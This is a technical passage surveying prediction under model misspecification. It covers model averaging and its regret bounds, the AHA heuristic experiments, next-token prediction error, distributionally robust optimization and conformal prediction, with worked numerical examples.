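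Marsden and colleagues say in their introduction that they give an example in which the best member has no predictive power and a mixture of two members has zero loss, but the preprint contains none. For discrete outcomes, no such example is possible with any of their four losses, because the loss is zero only if the mixture gives the actual outcome a probability of 1, which requires both members to do so too.

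### Computing the average

With N models, each round takes about N steps. For a continuous class, a grid fine enough to preserve the regret bound has about (RBn)^d models, which is about 10⁴³ when RB = 20, n = 1,000 and d = 10.

Foster and colleagues avoid the grid by drawing random parameter vectors in proportion to their weights. If the loss is convex in the parameters, the logarithm of the weights is concave, and the sampling can be done in polynomial time, though still too slowly to be practical. The bounded losses are not convex in the parameters. The regret bound still holds for them, but this approach gives no efficient way to compute the average.

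Faster methods have weaker guarantees. Jézéquel, Gaillard and Rudi (2020), in *Efficient improper learning for online logistic regression*, replace the integral with an optimization problem for each prediction. As Marsden and colleagues describe it, the method hedges by predicting as if it will receive both positive and negative examples in future rounds. Its regret bound is larger by a factor of RB, which is 20 in the example above. The method of Mourtada and Gaïffas has a similar drawback. Its excess risk bound is of order (d + R²B²)/n, where the second term is 40 times the first when d = 10 and RB = 20.

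Marsden and colleagues left open how to extend the 2020 method to outcomes with many possible values. Jézéquel, Gaillard and Rudi (2021) gave an algorithm for this case in *Mixability made efficient*, with a running time of order n⁴. Agarwal, Kale and Zimmert (2022), in *Efficient Methods for Online Multiclass Logistic Regression*, reduced the time per round to the order of the input dimension squared. The regret of both algorithms grows in proportion to B rather than log B. In their experiments, Marsden and colleagues averaged a few fitted models as a heuristic.

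### How much a wrong class costs

Feder and Polyanskiy (2021), in *Sequential prediction under log-loss and misspecification*, asked how much the best possible regret rises when the truth may come from a set Φ larger than the model class Θ. The answer for log loss has the form

$$\max_{\pi}\Bigl\{I(Y^n;\Phi)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,D(P_\phi\,\|\,\Theta)\Bigr\},$$

where π is a way of spreading weight over the distributions in Φ. The first term measures how much the data reveal about which distribution generated them. The second is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of those distributions from the nearest member of the class.

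A wrong class adds so little regret because of the minus sign. If the truth is far from the class, every member predicts badly, so the benchmark is easy to match. The hardest truths for the player are therefore in the class or just outside it. Feder and Polyanskiy proved that the regret lies between the well-specified values for Θ and for a slightly enlarged class, up to a vanishing term.

Vituri and Feder extended this result to predicting a single new outcome from a batch of data. They also computed the best worst-case excess risk for coins, with a class containing every chance of heads from 0.25 to 0.75. At n = 1,000, allowing the true coin to have any chance of heads raises this risk by only 0.2%.

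The optimal predictor in these results may mix distributions from all of Φ, whereas the aggregating algorithm mixes only members of the class. For the coins, Vituri and Feder found that the best mixture over the class alone has a total regret only about 0.3 bits above the well-specified value, and that this difference doesn't grow with n.

Even a small enlargement of the class can increase the order of the well-specified regret. In an example by Feder and Polyanskiy with infinitely many parameters, this regret is of order log n for the original class but log² n for any small enlargement. Vituri and Feder's results for data with inputs require the player to know the distribution of the inputs, but Corollary 4 does not.

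### Predicting long sequences

All of these guarantees compare log losses, and a good log loss relative to the class doesn't ensure that the predictor is close to the truth in other ways. This matters for language models, which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied such models when the class doesn't contain the true distribution of sequences. They measure error by the squared Hellinger distance between distributions of whole sequences:

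$$D_H^2(P,Q)=\int\bigl(\sqrt{dP}-\sqrt{dQ}\bigr)^2 .$$

Marsden, Duchi and Valiant look for a method whose error is at most C times that of the nearest member of the class, plus a term that goes to zero as the amount of data grows.

A member can be close to the truth by this measure and still have infinite log loss. Suppose it gives probability zero to 1% of the sequences that occur and the right relative probabilities to the other 99%. Its squared Hellinger distance from the truth is 0.01, but the aggregating algorithm drops it the first time one of the excluded sequences appears.

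Rohatgi and colleagues show that choosing the member with the lowest log loss can make C grow in proportion to the sequence length H, even if no member gives extreme probabilities. With H = 1,000 and a nearest member at squared distance 0.0001, the error could be about 0.1, ignoring constants. Any method that chooses a member by adding up a separate loss for each token has the same problem in the worst case. Their proof for these methods uses a very small misspecification, 2^(−H), so it leaves open whether the factor is unavoidable when the class is further from the truth.

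The data contain enough information to avoid this growth, since an existing method, the ρ-estimator, achieves a constant C while staying inside the class. It compares members in pairs, using a bounded function of their probability ratio, but the search this requires is impractical. For models with fixed features and a linear score, Rohatgi and colleagues prove under a standard cryptographic assumption that no efficient algorithm can make C grow much more slowly than a power of H. If there are only two possible tokens, an improper version of the ρ-estimator can reduce C to about H/K in polynomial time, for any fixed K. Leaving the class helps here by making the computation easier, since the original estimator already achieves a better factor inside it.

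## The experiments, and how averaging compares with Duchi's other methods

The aggregating algorithm is too slow for most real problems, so Marsden and colleagues tested a cheaper stand-in. They call it AHA, short for "A Heuristic Aggregation", and it works as follows:

1. Pick a random two thirds of the n training examples and find the parameter vector of length at most B that fits them best.
2. Do this K times.
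3. Weight each fit by exp(−its total loss on all n examples) and rescale the weights to sum to 1.
4. Predict with the weighted average of the K fitted distributions.

AHA takes its weights from the aggregating algorithm, but it averages only K members of the class, all fairly near the maximum likelihood fit. Marsden and colleagues prove nothing about AHA. The log N bound for N models doesn't apply to it, because that bound requires the models to be chosen in advance, and AHA uses the same examples to choose its models and to weight them.

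### Two small tests

One test uses synthetic data in which each input x has d = 10 independent standard normal entries. The outcome is normal with variance 1 and mean θ\*ᵀx + τh, where θ\* is a random vector of length 1 and h is a hidden standard normal variable. (The paper's printed density has a misplaced square.) The model class leaves out h and predicts a normal distribution with mean θᵀx and variance 1. Marsden and colleagues set τ to 0, 2.5 and 5, used up to 1,000 training examples and K = 20 fits, and averaged the results over 100 repeats.

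The other test uses logistic regression to tell 3s from 8s in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A seven-layer neural network trained on MNIST turns each image into a list of features. Marsden and colleagues replaced 0%, 5% or 20% of the handwritten digits with typed ones, which the network had not seen. They used up to 200 training examples, K = 10 fits and 10 repeats.

Both tests compare AHA with maximum likelihood under the same limit B on the length of the parameter vector. Marsden and colleagues tried 12 rules for setting B and show results only for the one that worked best for maximum likelihood. On the synthetic data, AHA's advantage over maximum likelihood grew with τ. On the digits, AHA's loss stayed stable as the share of typed digits rose, while maximum likelihood's loss increased. Marsden and colleagues report both results only as graphs.

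These tests provide little evidence about the slow rates in the theory. Proper predictors keep a 1/n rate in linear regression, so the synthetic test can only show a difference in constants. The digit test stops at 200 examples. Neither test includes the aggregating algorithm itself, or an equal-weight average, which would show whether AHA's weights matter. The digit test also omits the 2020 method of Jézéquel, Gaillard and Rudi, which has a proven guarantee for logistic regression.

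The model class in the synthetic experiment is also badly wrong, though in a simple way. The hidden variable leaves the centre of the outcome at θ\*ᵀx and only raises its variance, to 7.25 at τ = 2.5 and 26 at τ = 5. The total variation distance between the true distribution and the class is then 0.44 and 0.65, respectively. If an analyst estimated the variance along with θ, the class would contain the true distribution. The distance may be smaller in the digit test. It would be at most 0.05 or 0.2 if the logistic model were exactly right for handwritten digits.

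### How much AHA averages

The synthetic test is simple enough for a rough estimate of AHA's weights, if we ignore the limit on the length of θ. With least squares, the total loss of a fit θ_k exceeds that of the full-data fit θ̂ by half the sum of (x_iᵀ(θ_k − θ̂))² over the examples. A fit to two thirds of the data differs from θ̂ in each direction with variance of about (1 + τ²)/(2n), so the expected excess is

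$$\frac12\cdot n\cdot d\cdot\frac{1+\tau^2}{2n}=\frac{(1+\tau^2)\,d}{4}.$$

This is 2.5 at τ = 0, 18 at τ = 2.5 and 65 at τ = 5. The weights depend on how much the excess varies between fits. Its standard deviation is about 1.1 at τ = 0 and 29 at τ = 5. In a typical run at τ = 5, the best of 20 fits would beat the runner-up by about 5 and so get about 150 times its weight. By this estimate, AHA averages over several fits when the model is right and usually relies on one when the model is badly wrong.

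The aggregating algorithm, by contrast, puts most of its weight on vectors whose total loss is within about d/2 (here 5) of the minimum, at every τ. Without a limit on θ, its weighted average is exactly a bell curve centred on the maximum likelihood prediction, with a variance of about 1 + d/n. At n = 1,000, the variance rises only from 1 to 1.01, but at τ = 5 this cuts the excess risk from about 0.13 to 0.005. This bell curve is the regression version of the wider one that Mourtada and Gaïffas used, and Marsden and colleagues could have tested it with almost no extra work.

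AHA can still gain something at τ = 5, since any widening helps when the model's bell curve is far too narrow. If two fits have equal weights and centres 0.3 apart, and the outcome is 5 units from their midpoint, the loss is 12.5 for a single curve at the midpoint and 12.25 for the mixture, leaving out a constant. This difference of 0.25 is larger than the average excess risk of maximum likelihood, so occasional runs in which two fits nearly tie could produce much of AHA's lead. The limit on θ may change these figures, because the candidates for B include the true length, 1.

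### Typed digits as a minority

Marsden and colleagues measure the average loss over all digits, so their results don't show whether AHA helped with the typed ones. Duchi had already worked on how models treat such minorities. With his student Hongseok Namkoong, he studied distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which chooses parameters to minimize the loss under the worst distribution near the observed one.

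Namkoong's 2019 thesis, *Reliable machine learning via distributional robustness*, which Duchi co-supervised, starts from a concern much like that of the 2021 paper, that modelling assumptions rarely hold. Namkoong's reasons include changing environments and unmeasured variables. But Marsden and colleagues cite none of Duchi's papers on DRO and make no comparison with it.

Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, solve the problem

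$$\min_{\theta}\ \sup_{Q:\,D(Q\|P)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;X)].$$

P is the distribution of the training data, which an imaginary adversary may reweight into Q to make the loss as large as possible. ρ limits D, which measures how much Q differs from P. In their main experiments, D is half the average squared difference between the new weights and 1, so the adversary can move all the weight to any subset that makes up 1/(1 + 2ρ) of the data.

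Suppose model A has a loss of 0.1 on 90% of people and 1.1 on the other 10%, while model B has a loss of 0.25 on everyone. Model A has the lower average loss, 0.20, but B has the lower loss on the worst-off group. With the reweighting above, A's worst-case loss is 0.2 + 0.3√(2ρ) until it reaches 1.1 at ρ = 4.5. DRO therefore selects B when ρ exceeds about 0.014.

The aggregating algorithm would end up putting almost all its weight on A. After 1,000 people, A's total loss is about 200 and B's is 250, so A has e⁵⁰ times the weight of B. The algorithm's regret is tiny, but its loss on the minority stays at about 1.1 per person.

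DRO always returns a single parameter vector, so it is a proper predictor and the lower bound of Marsden and colleagues applies to it. It changes the objective but still chooses a predictor from the model class, whereas averaging keeps the usual objective and produces a predictor outside the class.

### What DRO achieved on typed digits

Duchi and Namkoong also mixed typed digits into MNIST. They trained logistic regression on 60,000 images of all ten digits, using features from a neural network, and measured the error on typed digits alone. The table gives error rates in percent. "Ordinary" means the fit with the lowest average loss, and DRO uses ρ = 50, which is enough to put all the weight on the hardest 1% of the data.

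| Typed share of training data | All typed digits: ordinary | All typed digits: DRO | Typed 9s: ordinary | Typed 9s: DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.35 | 16.78 | 30.12 | 25.98 |
| 0.1% | 12.14 | 10.40 | 21.95 | 17.03 |
| 1% | 6.01 | 5.18 | 10.73 | 5.81 |
| 10% | 2.10 | 0.61 | 3.44 | 0.59 |

With this gain, accuracy on handwritten digits fell by at most 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points, and the error stayed below 1%. DRO didn't always help. When the training data included no typed digits, its error on typed 6s was 38.4%, compared with 35.6% for the ordinary fit.

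In another experiment, Duchi and Namkoong classified photographs of dogs into 120 breeds. They counted a prediction as correct if the right breed was among the model's top five. DRO raised accuracy on the hardest breed from 3% to 17%, and overall accuracy from 28% to 38%. DRO normally lowers average performance somewhat, so they suspect part of the overall gain came from reduced overfitting.

### When a wrong model makes DRO useful

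Duchi and Namkoong describe cases in which the model can fit each of several groups separately but not the whole population. Suppose 90% of the data come from a bell curve centred at −3 and 10% from one centred at 3, both with variance 1, and the model must be a single bell curve with that variance. The ordinary fit is centred at −2.4. Half the squared distance from there to a group's centre is 0.18 for the majority and 14.6 for the minority. As DRO protects ever smaller subgroups, the centre of its fit moves towards 0, where both figures are 4.5. DRO doesn't require data on who belongs to which group.

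The aggregating algorithm would settle near −2.4, like the ordinary fit. Duchi and Namkoong note that a mixture model could represent the groups directly, but fitting one is generally a non-convex problem, while DRO can keep the problem convex.

DRO would not help in the hidden-variable test. Duchi and Namkoong show that if a linear model has the right centre and the noise around it is symmetric with a single peak, the true θ also minimises the worst-case loss. The hidden variable only makes the noise wider, so DRO and maximum likelihood would estimate the same θ\*, and DRO might need more data. This test requires a wider predicted distribution, which averaging provides.

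The protection also slows learning. With bounded losses and the reweighting above, DRO's worst-case loss approaches the lowest in the class at a rate of about 1/√n. If the adversary may concentrate weight more freely, the rate can slow to n^(−1/3) or worse. Duchi and Namkoong prove that these rates are the best possible up to logarithmic factors. Averaging's rate is (log n)/n, but that rate is for average loss on data like the training data.

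### Prediction sets that survive a shift

*John Duchi*, a profile page from Stanford Data Science, lists efficient and robust methods for large-scale optimization among his goals, along with learning procedures that make the best use of scarce resources such as computation and privacy. He also wants tools that assess and guarantee the validity of machine-learned systems and the confidence people should have in them. His work on conformal prediction serves this last aim. A conformal method outputs a set of plausible answers and controls how often the set contains the right one, which is called its coverage.

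The basic version needs a fitted model and a separate validation set. It scores each validation example by how badly the model did, such as by the distance between prediction and outcome. For 95% coverage, it uses roughly the 95th percentile of these scores as a threshold. The prediction set for a new input contains every answer whose score is below the threshold. A worse model makes the sets larger, but they still reach the intended coverage however wrong the model is, as long as new examples come from the same distribution as the validation examples.

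Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, a paper that Duchi co-wrote, let the distribution change after validation. They borrow DRO's limit ρ on the size of the change but leave the model as it is. Instead, they raise the threshold to the highest percentile that a change of that size could require. With the same measure of distance as above, a threshold at the old level β still covers a share of at least

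$$g(\beta)=\beta-\sqrt{2\rho\,\beta(1-\beta)}$$

of the new data. For 95% coverage with ρ = 0.01, β must be about 0.973, so with 1,000 validation scores the threshold moves from about the 951st smallest to about the 973rd. A small further correction makes the guarantee exact for any finite validation set. If ρ is 4.5, large enough to allow a shift to any subgroup of 10%, β rises to 0.9997, which is nearly the largest score.

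The method therefore depends on choosing a sensible ρ, but the future shift is unknown. Cauchois and colleagues estimate ρ by searching the validation data for regions where coverage is poor. They call the approach heuristic, but prove that it works under strong assumptions.

They tested it on new versions of two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, whose creators had carefully repeated the original procedures. Ordinary conformal sets covered 88% of the new CIFAR-10 images instead of 95%, and 80% of the new ImageNet images instead of 90%. The robust sets covered more images in both collections and were not much larger.

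Another of their tests combined a wrong model with a shift in the inputs. The outcome depended on one direction of the input, and they gradually rotated the direction used in the score away from it. Under the shift, the coverage of ordinary sets fell further as the rotation increased. The robust sets kept the intended coverage over a fairly wide range of rotations.

Cauchois and colleagues criticize DRO as a way of training models. They say that robust models are often conservative, seem to sacrifice accuracy, and may still fail under natural shifts. They propose instead to accept that accuracy may fall and to report uncertainty honestly.

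### Coverage without a fixed distribution

*Online Conformal Prediction via Online Optimization* (Areces, Mohri and colleagues, including Duchi, 2025) drops the limit on how far the data may shift. Its method predicts each threshold as a linear function of recent scores. It adjusts the coefficients after every outcome, raising the threshold after a miss and lowering it slightly after a hit.

Its guarantees depend on the data:

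- If an adversary picks the data and the scores are bounded, the share of covered outcomes still approaches the target over time.
- If the right threshold really is a linear function of the recent past, coverage approaches the target at each individual time, given what has happened so far.
- If the linear rule is wrong but the process settles into a stable long-run pattern, the method's coverage at each time approaches that of the best linear rule.

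The last guarantee resembles a bound on excess risk, with the linear rules as the model class. Areces and colleagues get it without leaving that class. They also find that steps that shrink quickly speed up learning on regular data but weaken the guarantee against an adversary.

They registered an experiment on forecasts of Texas electricity demand before collecting the test data, covering about 5,000 five-minute readings from December 2024 and January 2025. Their sets were 11% smaller on average than the best competing method's, and their quantile loss, which measures how well the thresholds fit, was 31% lower. The competitors had an advantage because their settings were tuned on the test data. The scores were strongly correlated over time, which suits a linear rule. On stock data with weakly correlated scores, the methods performed about equally.

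### Comparing the guarantees

The methods differ in what they allow to go wrong and in what they compare themselves with.

| Method | What may go wrong | What it guarantees | Relative to what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregating algorithm | The truth may lie outside the class | Regret of order d log n on any sequence | The best single member on the same sequence |
| DRO | New data may differ from the training data by up to ρ | Worst-case loss close to the lowest possible | The best single member for the worst case |
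| Robust validation | The same shift, with any model | Coverage of at least the target | A fixed target |
| Online conformal prediction | The data may follow no fixed law | Long-run coverage close to the target | A fixed target |

The aggregating algorithm's regret bound holds for any sequence, so it also holds when the data shift, as long as the algorithm keeps receiving outcomes. But the bound compares the algorithm with the single member that does best over the whole period, even if one member is best before a shift and another after it. Once an analyst stops updating the weights and uses the average on new data, the excess risk guarantee holds only if the new data come from the same distribution as the old data.

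On the hidden-variable data at τ = 5, a method can have a good loss but poor coverage. With many examples, both maximum likelihood and the aggregating algorithm predict a bell curve with variance close to 1. Its central 95% interval extends about 2 units on either side of the centre. The outcomes have a standard deviation of 5.1, so the interval contains only 30% of them. The excess risk is still close to zero because every other member of the class is also too narrow. A conformal set around the same centre would extend about 10 units on either side and contain 95% of outcomes. Robust validation with ρ = 0.01 would widen this to about 11.3.

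A conformal set doesn't show which answers inside it are more likely, so it can't replace a probability forecast. An analyst could use both by fitting an average of models and then using its log loss as the conformal score.

Regret and coverage are more closely related when the regret concerns the threshold. Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025), in *The Relationship Between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction*, found that standard regret guarantees for thresholds imply correct overall coverage when examples are independent draws from one distribution, but not when an adversary chooses them. Liu, Dobriban and Orabona, in *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms*, showed that a bound on a different quantity, "linearized regret", implies coverage for any online algorithm, even on adversarial data. The regret bound of Marsden and colleagues concerns the loss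 of whole distributions, so neither result shows that it guarantees coverage.
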